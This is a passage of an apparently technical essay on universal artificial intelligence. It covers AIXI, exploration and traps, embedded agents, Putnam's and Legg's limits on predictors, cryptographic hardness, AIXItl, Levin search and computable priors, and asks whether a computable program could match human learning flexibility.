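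Leike and Hutter consider the universal computers behind such priors unnatural. But accepting only computers with short interpreters on a standard machine might not exclude a prior that dogmatically favors doing nothing, because that policy takes very few bits to describe. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice. They say a possible remedy is to train an approximate predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. An agent trained this way starts with more knowledge, so the remedy supports the existence claim more than the generality claim.

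A person can also hold a belief of this kind, for example that anyone who leaves the village comes to ruin, and never test it. But evolution has tended to remove inborn fears that kept animals from food, and a traveller who comes back unharmed can correct a learned fear. Engineers can similarly test many versions of a program and discard those that do nothing.

### Exploring enough in the long run

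A repair for AIXI's lack of exploration comes from a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, applied it to a general agent, which repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with the chances given by its current beliefs.
2. It acts as if that environment were the true one, for about as long as it normally looks ahead.
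3. It updates its beliefs and draws again.

In the lever example, the right lever pays in one of every twenty environments drawn. The agent therefore tries this lever after about twenty draws on average, and keeps pulling it if it pays. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, only about one in a hundred of the environments drawn has no punishment for acting. Once the agent acts and is not punished, the weight of ν drops to zero.

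Leike and colleagues proved that this agent's expected shortfall from the best performance goes to zero in the limit in every environment of the class. They give no rate and think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class. On the lock, Thompson sampling has no advantage over entering the codes in order.

Proving a limit on the reward lost along the way required assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Under that assumption, its total loss compared with an agent that knew the environment grows more slowly than time. For example, if the loss equalled the square root of the number of steps, the agent would lose the equivalent of 1,000 full rewards in its first million steps, or 0.1% of the maximum possible reward.

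The results differ for a stricter standard, strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the shortfall to vanish with probability one in every life. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) argued that no deterministic agent can meet this standard with any reasonable form of discounting. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) found that a randomising agent, Inq, can meet it if Inq looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

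*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also shows that no computable agent can have such a guarantee for all computable environments, so no real program can have it. If human behaviour is computable, people don't have it either, and human flexibility must be something weaker.

### Traps

An agent that acts can make permanent mistakes. Suppose it must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to full reward forever and the other to none. No amount of computation shows which is which, so without further knowledge the agent gets no reward half the time. A predictor doesn't face this danger, because its predictions don't change what happens next.

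Thorough exploration makes traps more dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that meet the strict standard of optimality in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They showed that, with probability one, any given event, such as the agent's own destruction, either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it.

This happens because an environment may contain opportunities that appear only rarely. To be sure of not missing a better policy, the agent has to keep trying every course of action forever. If one of them carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent. The agent can avoid destruction only by becoming unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world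 could reach that state only by losing much of its ability.

The theorem assumes that no course of action yields nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say that, for the asymptotically optimal agents researchers have described, the result holds even without this assumption.

Another problem with the optimality standard is that an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal, because its performance is compared with the best possible from its present position. Sample complexity, the count of an agent's poor steps, has a similar flaw. Lattimore and colleagues point out that, in some artificial classes of environments, an agent can minimise this count by jumping straight into a trap, where it can never again do worse than the best available. Meeting these standards is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching human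 flexibility.

Known dangers are easier to handle. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which a safe action brings a reward of 1, and a risky action brings a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the agent's life before it receives the reward. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always playing safe has a total value of 1, and always taking the risk has an expected total value of 2/3, so a planner that knows these odds plays safe.

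Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing observations, so the probabilities it assigns to the next observation can sum to less than one. The shortfall can be read as a chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real danger.

Much of the theory of learning by trial and error rules out traps by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Many video games nearly satisfy this assumption because a player who dies can try again. Outside games, people depend on teachers to help them avoid traps. Parents keep small children away from stairs, and people can learn from others that a berry is poisonous without eating it.

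Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help goes to zero. In a simple test environment with permanent mistakes, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and earlier agents with optimality guarantees. The design gives up guaranteed optimality for safer exploration, as people do when they learn from others. Learning from a teacher is also compatible with the generality claim, as long as the teaching counts as experience.

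### An agent inside its world

AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment, and only actions, observations and rewards pass between them. But a real machine is part of its environment. It gives off heat, drains a battery and takes time to answer.

Suppose a machine trades with a partner who can measure its temperature. If both cooperate, each gets 2. The machine could get 3 by cheating a cooperating partner, but finding a way to cheat takes a long calculation, which heats the machine. The partner therefore refuses to cooperate with a hot machine, which then gets only 1. AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI, goes through about $2^l$ programs before each move, so it is always hot and always gets 1. A very short program that cooperates without a long calculation gets 2.

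The guarantee that AIXItl outperforms such programs assumes that only its chosen actions affect the environment. AIXItl cannot choose to compute less, because the amount of computation is not one of its actions. Russell and Subramanian's definition of a bounded-optimal program can avoid this problem, because it scores a program by the results of running it on a particular machine.

The problem matters little for most video games, where the machine's heat doesn't affect the score and the running budget already limits computation. It matters more for a robot that must save power. People are also part of their world, and they learn from experience when to stop thinking, rest or write something down. A program can learn these things if its actions include control over its own computation.

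AIXI also cannot correctly predict another AIXI agent. It considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no environment that contains another AIXI is among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead describes an agent that considers whole universes that include itself and predicts its own actions along with its observations.

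The agent's predictions can converge on the truth only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues ensure this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. If giving either definite answer would make that answer false, the device answers at random.

An agent of this kind can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two identical copies each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always gains by defecting. The embedded agent knows that its copy will choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

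Genewein and colleagues say this framework addresses both AIXI's separation from its world and its inability to consider other universal agents. But it remains an ideal, because no computer can supply the oracle exactly. It also does not solve the problem of exploration. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a state in which each acts best according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions that no agent tries.

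People have no oracle, and they often predict others by imagining what they themselves would do in the same situation. That works well enough when both have similar brains and upbringings, and a program trained on human behaviour could use the same shortcut.

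## Limits that bind every bounded learner

Solomonoff's predictor eventually learns every computable sequence, but no computer can run it. A real learner has to be a computable program, and to play a game in real time it also has to be fast. Every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequences. If standard assumptions in cryptography are right, some short, fast programs produce sequences that no fast predictor can learn.

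### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nobody could design a "cleverest possible" learning machine. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam required such a machine to be computable and to learn any computable pattern eventually. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains why no method can do both.

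The proof uses the predictor to construct a sequence that defeats it. At each step, a program runs the predictor on the bits so far. It writes a 0 if the predicted probability of a 1 is above 1/2, and a 1 otherwise. For example, the predictor could be Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after n bits containing k ones.

| Bits so far | Probability given to a 1 | Next bit | Probability given to that bit |
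|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1 0 1 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The bits alternate forever. A child would soon see the pattern, but the predictor never gives the bit that comes next more than an even chance. We could repair it by having it expect 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for as long as the data fit, and use Laplace's rule otherwise. The construction then produces 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which defeats the repaired predictor. Every further repair creates a new predictor, and the construction produces a sequence that defeats it too.

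This limit also applies to a predictor that guesses at random. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that the program generating the sequence can calculate how likely each guess is and write the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Carnap replied that a learner need not handle every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he wanted to admit only laws in which the next item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. Putnam answered that people could discover the prime-number pattern, so an adequate theory of learning had to allow for it. Putnam is right about that example, but it doesn't follow that people can discover every computable pattern.

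Putnam thought human science escapes his proof. Scientists propose hypotheses over time, and they can always accept the earliest proposal that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No computable procedure can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some that fail to give predictions, so a complete supply would have to be uncomputable. A Bayesian program with the same supply would also find the truth. Putnam's comparison therefore favours people only if human creativity is uncomputable, and he gave no evidence that it is.

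The proof doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, because the predictor is uncomputable. Its predictions are still limit computable, but Sterkenburg shows that there is no best method even if we count every limit-computable method as a learning method. For each such method, we can construct a limit-computable sequence that it never learns.

### Predictors that learn every simple sequence

Putnam's proof leaves open whether a short program could learn every sequence that is reasonably simple. Legg says that a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. His theorem is that if a predictor p learns every sequence with a description length of at most n bits, then

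$$K(p)\ \ge\ n-c$$

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n. The predictor has to be about as complex as the most complex sequences in the range it covers.

The proof follows from Putnam's construction. The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor p and a short routine that reverses its predictions. If p is a million bits long and the routine is 500, the defeating sequence has a description of at most 1,000,500 bits. A million-bit predictor therefore cannot learn every sequence with a description of that length or shorter.

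Legg also describes a predictor that nearly reaches this limit. It stores a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits produce output forever rather than stopping or getting stuck. To predict bit k+1, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have produced k+1 bits, then uses the prediction of one that agrees with the data so far. After enough bits, only programs that predict correctly are left. Storing h takes about n bits, and no general method can compute it, because that would require knowing which programs ever stop.

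The theorem rules out a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity, but a short program can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a program that looks for repetition and copies the last cycle can learn a repeating picture of any size, even one that takes a trillion bits to describe.

Legg also found a much more general short predictor. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one that fits the data to predict the next bit. It learns every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough n, so the sequences it fails to learn are practically impossible to compute. This is encouraging for the generality claim, but the predictor is extremely slow. After only 50 bits, it may need $2^{102}$ steps for the next prediction, or about 160 million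 years at $10^{15}$ steps per second.

For any fast predictor, a slightly slower program can generate a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor and writing the opposite of each bit it predicts. Legg notes that his theorem therefore also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time. No program within a brain's computing budget can learn to predict every sequence that a program with a slightly larger budget can generate.

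#### The initial program and what it learns later

K(p) measures the predictor before it sees the first bit of the sequence. If a million-bit learning algorithm has already trained on a trillion bits of text, the trained system's description can be up to about a trillion bits long. The theorem then allows it to learn many more sequences than the untrained algorithm could. A short general learner may thus become a powerful predictor through experience, as the generality claim requires.

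Making the system longer helps only if the added length contains the right information. Adding a trillion recorded coin tosses, for example, wouldn't improve it. Legg observes that for the hardest sequences, the predictor needs special information, such as the number h, that it can't get by observing the sequence. But people don't seem to have such information either, and there is no sign that the environments in which they are flexible require it.

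#### Finding a predictor by proof

Legg's theorem also limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors. A program could search through all proofs in a formal system until it finds one that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, and then print that predictor. The program needs only a fixed amount of code and the number n, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. But the program is itself a description of the predictor, and the theorem requires any such description to be at least about n bits long. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if the system is consistent. Legg estimates that an n of about 1,000 is large enough.

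He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. These limits leave less hope of deriving the most powerful learners from an elegant theory. They don't prevent engineers from finding a program that matches people, because engineers can test a program on new games without proving that it learns every simple sequence.

### Short programs that no fast learner can predict

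Putnam's construction makes a different sequence for each predictor. Cryptographers believe they have a stronger construction, in which short, fast programs generate sequences that defeat every fast predictor at once.

Their basic assumption is that one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly but cannot quickly invert it, even on average. Evaluation takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Given the function's output for a random input, any polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, finds a matching input with a probability that shrinks faster than one over any power of that length. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate one-way function for ordinary computers, because nobody has published a fast way for them to recover the primes from the product.

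Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed that any one-way function can be turned into a pseudorandom generator. Such a generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A fast predictor that guessed 51 per cent of a million bits correctly would provide such a test. It would get 510,000 of the generator's bits right, but on real coin tosses it would get 500,000, give or take about 500. Counting its correct guesses would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, so no fast predictor can do this well.

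In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali extended the idea to functions that a learner can query. The generator turns one key into two new keys, each of which it turns into two more, and so on. The bits of the input determine whether to take the left or right key at each level, and the last key is the output. There are $2^{128}$ possible 128-bit inputs, but computing the output for any one of them takes only 128 steps down the tree.

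A learner can't predict the answers even if it chooses its own questions. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the reason. A fast learner that succeeded on these functions would still fail on truly random ones, so its accuracy would distinguish the two. The argument applies whether the learner's hypotheses are rules, neural networks or anything else. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that even quite simple classes of functions, such as those computed by finite automata, are hard to learn if certain cryptographic problems, including factoring, are hard.

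For example, a small cipher and its 128-bit key might take 10,000 bits to describe. Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 10,000 mistakes on the cipher's endless output. A program that tried the keys one by one would need about $2^{127}$ attempts on average. At $10^{15}$ operations per second and one key per operation, the search would take five million billion years. The agent facing the combination lock lacked information about the codes it hadn't tried, whereas a short stretch of the cipher's output is enough to identify the key, and the program lacks only the computation to find it.

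The theorem describes what happens as keys get longer, so it gives no minimum key length for a learner with a brain's computing budget. The 128-bit estimate also assumes that the cipher has no weakness that allows a faster attack.

### What follows if one-way functions do not exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which means that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a related conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Even if a refutation is correct, one-way functions could still exist, because inverting them only has to take longer than polynomial time.

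If one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, don't exist, learning becomes much easier. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random*, concluded that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not". A universal computer with a time limit can be treated as a function that takes a random program and returns its output. This function is easy to compute, so if there are no one-way functions, it is also easy to invert on average. A fast algorithm can then take the observed data and return a random program that would have produced them. Running that program further predicts what comes next. This is close to Solomonoff induction restricted to fast programs. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the equivalence as a formal theorem about recovering the random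 choices behind a program's output.

Impagliazzo and Levin left many details open. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, worked them out for data with a hidden state. At the start, a fast random process chooses a secret of s bits. At each stage, a fast program produces an observation and may change its secret state. The learner knows neither the secret nor the program. It has to give nearly correct probabilities for the next observation, with a total error of at most ε. Hirahara and Nanashima proved that a polynomial-time learner can do this at a randomly chosen stage, with probability $1-\delta$, after a number of observations of the order of

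$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

For a 1,000-bit secret, an error of 0.1 and a failure rate of 0.1, this is about a million observations, up to a constant factor. Such a learner exists if and only if there are no infinitely-often one-way functions. These functions must be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths, but may be easy to invert for the rest.

The result applies to predicting data from efficient processes, and its guarantee holds only on average over the possible secrets. It doesn't ensure success in every environment or solve the problem of exploration. Polynomial time can also be far too long. A learner that needed $n^{10}$ steps would take $10^{30}$ steps on a 1,000-bit input.

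*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when it is hard, on average, to compute the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a polynomial time limit. A fast learner that could reliably find the shortest fast program that prints its data would therefore break all cryptography that relies on one-way functions.

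### Do these limits favour people?

The theorems show that no program can learn everything. This would prevent programs from matching a person only if people could learn something that every program of the same size and speed fails to learn, and the theorems give no example of this.

If human behaviour is computable, Putnam's construction applies to people too. For any person, there is a sequence that contains the opposite of whatever that person would predict. In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built machines that played a crude version of this as a game against people. A person repeatedly chose between two options, and the machine predicted each choice from the earlier ones. The machines won more often than chance.

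A person can do well on a sequence that defeats a particular program, as the alternating bits show, but that case was easy because Laplace's rule is such a weak predictor. The defeating sequence for a program with a brain's running budget may depend on $10^{15}$ operations for every bit, which nobody could follow in their head. The program would also fail on the sequence made to defeat the person. If people keep finding patterns that a given program misses, this is evidence against that program, but a better program may find them.

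Legg's theorem also applies to people. At the high synapse count, an adult's predictor takes up to $5\times10^{15}$ bits to describe, so there are sequences with descriptions up to about that length that a person cannot learn. In practice people fail at much shorter descriptions. No one without the key can predict the output of the 10,000-bit cipher, not even professional cryptographers with computers.

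Nobody knows whether one-way functions exist, but neither answer would give people an advantage over programs, so the question doesn't help the sceptic either. If one-way functions exist, both people and programs fail on well-designed ciphers. If they don't, polynomial-time programs can predict a very wide range of processes on average, which supports the generality claim.

Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all functions, these results identify particular computable sequences that a given learner cannot handle. They show that no computable program can succeed in every computable world. The claim that an agent with a human brain's computing budget could match human flexibility doesn't require such success.

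### Could evolution have supplied the missing knowledge?

A sceptic can still argue that people are born with knowledge that a learner couldn't work out for itself. Someone with a cipher's key can predict its output with very little computation, while a learner without the key can't predict it. Evolution may have put similar knowledge into the genome. A program could contain the same knowledge, so the existence claim would still hold. But the generality claim would fail if a program with little built-in knowledge could never acquire it, and the construction claim would be in doubt if engineers couldn't find it either.

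The usual reply is that evolution was also a search with limited computation. Cotra estimates that it used about $10^{41}$ operations, or $2^{136}$. If each operation had tested one random 256-bit key, the chance of finding the right one would have been $2^{136}/2^{256}=2^{-120}$. Evolution could have found such a key only if partly correct keys gave some advantage. In that case, another search method could use the same clues.

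Valiant made this reply more precise in 2009 by modelling evolution as a kind of learning in which selection responds only to how well each variant performs on average. He showed that efficient algorithms can learn anything that can evolve this way in a reasonable number of generations. Algorithms can also learn some rules from random examples even though those rules cannot evolve in his model, such as a rule that checks whether a particular hidden set of bits contains an even number of ones.

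Hirahara and Nanashima prove a related limit on what any fast process can produce. They use a measure called computational depth, which is high when a string has a short description that takes a very long time to run. A table of perfect moves for chess endings with seven pieces is an example, since it fills many terabytes but a short program could compute it eventually. If a random process can run in somewhat less than t steps, the probability that it produces a string with a depth of more than k bits is, up to a constant factor, at most

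$$t\cdot 2^{-k}$$

With $t=10^{41}$, a depth of more than 236 bits has a probability of about $2^{-100}$. Simulating the animals' surroundings as well would take many more steps, but the limit on depth grows only with the logarithm of $t$, so even $10^{100}$ steps would raise it to about 430 bits. A genome of billions of bits is therefore very unlikely to contain much information that only a computation far longer than evolution could reveal.

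But low depth doesn't make the knowledge easy to learn. A random key has almost no depth, because its shortest description is the key itself, yet a learner without it can't predict the cipher. The genome would give people this kind of advantage only if their environment depended on the same key. The part of the environment most likely to do so is other people, whose brains grew from nearly the same genome. But human behaviour did not evolve to be unpredictable to outsiders in the way a cipher is designed to be, and a program can learn from large amounts of human speech and writing.

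The sceptic's stronger point is about the amount of computation required. Valiant's result concerns polynomial time, and the limit on depth allows for knowledge that takes $10^{41}$ operations to find, far more than even the largest training runs use. If finding the knowledge people are born with took most of evolution's computation, engineers would have to copy it from living brains, recover it from records of human behaviour, or discover a search that needs far less computation.

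## Universal induction by search on a finite computer

The most direct way to carry out universal induction on a real computer is to generate programs one after another and test them. This search needs almost no knowledge of the world, so a version that needed no more computation than a human brain would be strong evidence for the generality claim. Researchers have proved that several versions eventually match the best program of a given size, but the computation each requires grows exponentially with the length of that program or of a proof about it.

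### AIXItl step by step

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter assumes that some program of at most l bits, running for at most t steps per decision, behaves intelligently enough. A computer could then run every program within those limits at each decision and use the best output. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. The hard part is recognising the best output, because nobody can compute a program's expected reward under the universal prior.

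Hutter's AIXItl therefore requires two outputs from every program: an action and an estimate of the reward that the program will collect from then on. A program that always gave the highest possible estimate would always be chosen, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate. If rewards are never negative, one way to write such a program is to count only the reward from environments that it has already worked through, since any others can only add to the total. The procedure described by Hutter comes down to this:

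1. Before the first decision, the computer writes out every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a chosen limit on the length of proofs. It checks which strings prove that some program never overestimates its reward, and it keeps those programs.
2. It discards every program longer than l bits.
3. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps. If a program has not finished by then, its estimate counts as zero.
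4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate, receives the next observation and reward, and returns to step 3.

Suppose AIXItl is choosing among three programs in a game worth at most one point. The first would move left and has an estimated score of 0.3. The second would move right and has an estimated score of 0.6. The third would win every time, but the highest estimate that can be justified for it is 0.1. AIXItl moves right because the second program has the highest estimate.

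Hutter's theorem covers every program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per decision and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits. After any history, AIXItl acts on an estimate of future reward at least as high as that program's. The theorem compares estimates, not rewards received, so it doesn't guarantee that AIXItl will earn as much as a program like the third one. Hutter doubts that good decisions can arise without some process that justifies them, but he accepts that this process may not yield a provable estimate in reasonable time. Nobody knows how to prove such an estimate for a neural network with billions of weights, let alone for a brain.

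Hutter also considered a more direct approach, where the agent averages over all short, fast environment programs and plans ahead. With four buttons and only 16 possible observations, an agent looking ten steps ahead must consider $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, sequences of button presses and observations. The agent is guaranteed to outperform only other agents that plan by brute force, and Hutter notes that brute-force chess players are very poor when given a reasonable amount of time. AIXItl avoids this weakness because its candidate programs can use any shortcut.

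### The constant factor

AIXItl takes about $t\cdot 2^{l}$ steps for each decision, plus about $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps beforehand to check the proofs. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so Hutter expects checking the proofs to take far more steps than all the decisions in a reasonable lifetime.

He concludes that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, in the same time "up to an (unfortunately very large) constant factor". The factor, $2^l$, is constant in that it does not grow with the number of decisions. That is enough for a theorem about what is computable in principle, but the existence claim fixes the running budget, so AIXItl's relevance depends on the size of the factor. If a human-level program were only 100 bits long and used a brain's full budget, AIXItl would need $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times as much computation. On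 a machine with a brain's budget, one second of play would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years.

Even if the factor were small, the theorem could not establish the existence claim, because it assumes that a good program exists. Hutter calls that assumption "the very basis of AI". The AIXItl agent itself, however, can be very short. Its program contains no facts about the world, and the program's length grows only with the logarithms of l, t and $l_P$. With no limit on computation, a general agent with hardly any knowledge could therefore match any program whose estimates are provable.

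### How far enumeration reaches

A human lifetime's computation, about $10^{24}$ operations on the central estimate, is roughly $2^{80}$. A search with this budget that spent one operation on each program would cover programs of at most 80 bits, or ten characters of text. The Python line `print("01"*500)` is 120 bits long, so the search would not get to it. Testing a program also takes far more than one operation. If each program gets as much computation as a brain performs in one second, the search covers programs of only about 30 bits.

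| Total computation | Longest programs at one operation each | Longest programs at $10^{15}$ operations each |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime, $10^{24}$ | 80 bits | 30 bits |
| A training run of $10^{27}$ | 90 bits | 40 bits |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution, $10^{41}$ | 136 bits | 86 bits |

Every doubling of computation adds one bit. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, enumeration will gain two bits a year.

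Evolution kept variants that worked slightly better and built on them. It clearly did not enumerate genomes, because it produced one whose functional part has about 500 million bits. The arithmetic therefore shows that a successful search must either learn from partial successes or start with knowledge about where to look, but it doesn't refute the construction claim.

### Levin search

AIXItl needs limits on length and running time in advance. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search that needs neither, for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a share $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the available time, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. If p solves the problem in t steps, including the check, the search ends within about

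$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot t$$

steps. This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the search benefits from whichever one has the best combination of length and speed. In the version described by Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, the computer works in rounds with a time limit that doubles after each failure, and it finishes within twice this bound. For a program that takes 1,000 steps, a machine with $10^{15}$ steps per second would need about these times, or at most twice as long:

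| Length of the program | Search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | a millionth of a second |
| 40 bits | 1 second |
| 60 bits | 13 days |
| 80 bits | 38,000 years |
| 100 bits | 40 billion years |

For a 400-bit solution, Özkural notes, the search takes about $2^{400}$ times the solution's own running time.

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can use Levin search to look for a program that reproduces its past observations, because it can easily check whether the program does. Finding a good policy is harder, because a policy's success depends on events that have not happened yet. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) as an example of a problem that does not fit Levin's method.

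The same paper presents an algorithm that replaces the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ with 5. The user supplies a precise specification of the problem, and the algorithm divides its time between three processes. One, with 10 per cent of the time, goes through all proofs and looks for programs that provably meet the specification within a provable time limit. Another 10 per cent goes to calculating those limits for the case at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes to running the program that currently has the lowest limit. For any program p with a proven time limit $t_p(x)$ on input x, the total time is at most

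$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit, and $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about $2n^3$ operations. Nobody has yet found a provably correct method that takes about $n^2\log n$, but if one exists, this algorithm would be at most about five times slower on large enough tables.

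The difficulty is that $c_p$ is at least $40\cdot 2^{L+1}$ for a proof of L bits, which is more than $10^{302}$ steps for a proof of only 1,000 bits. The factor of 5 matters only for tables so large that multiplying them takes more steps than that. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. The algorithm doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems, such as a game without instructions.

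### Computable versions of the universal prior

The universal prior gives a slow program as much weight as a fast one of the same length. A speed prior gives slow programs less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Hutter studied a variant that gives a program p the weight

$$\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t}$$

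if p takes t steps to print the data. Doubling the running time then costs as much weight as adding one bit to the program.

This preference for speed reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in $n^2$ steps. Its weight after n bits is $2^{-1{,}000}/n^2$, so the predictor's total log loss is at most $1{,}000+2\log_2 n$ bits. After a million bits of data, this bound is about 1,040 bits, compared with 1,000 without the speed penalty. Filan and colleagues proved that their predictor also succeeds with random sources if a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time.

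Unlike the universal prior, the speed prior is computable, because it favors fast explanations, but computing it is still very slow. The best method that Filan and colleagues found takes exponential time in the amount of data for sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, and doubly exponential time for arbitrary data. They also proved that no polynomial-time method exists.

Logical induction, published by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is a different computable scheme. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the ten-billionth digit of π is a 7", before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day it considers more trading strategies, and it sets prices so that no polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited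 amount. If it kept pricing a series of true and easily recognised statements at 0.5, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying every ticket, so the prices have to approach 1.

The limiting prices keep much of the strength of Solomonoff induction, since they give any string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it. Each day's prices are also computable. But Garrabrant and colleagues proved that replacing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days produces another logical inductor, so one could give absurd prices for the first trillion days. The scheme shows that a computable reasoner can have strong properties in the long run, but it doesn't guarantee good performance within any finite lifetime.

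### How knowledge changes the cost

Levin search assumes that the searcher has no reason to prefer one program over another of the same length. With knowledge, some programs become much more probable than their length suggests. Solomonoff measured the cost of a search by the ratio

$$\frac{t}{P}$$

where t is the solution's running time and P is the probability that the searcher gives it beforehand. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes his name for this ratio, the "conceptual jump size". Without knowledge P is $2^{-\ell}$, which gives Levin's bound again.

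Suppose the solution is a 300-bit program made of six parts of 50 bits each. From scratch, finding it takes about $2^{300}$, or $2\times10^{90}$, trials. If the searcher has already learned a library in which each of the six parts has a probability of 1/100, the probability of the whole program is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^6=10^{-12}$$

and the search takes about $10^{12}$ trials. At 1,000 operations per trial, a machine with a brain's running budget would finish in about a second.

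The searcher first has to build the library. Finding one 50-bit part by blind search takes about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, trials, which is 19 minutes on the same machine. Finding all six takes just under two hours, provided that there are six earlier problems that each need only a different one of them. Without those problems, the searcher has no way to identify a useful part until it has found all six.

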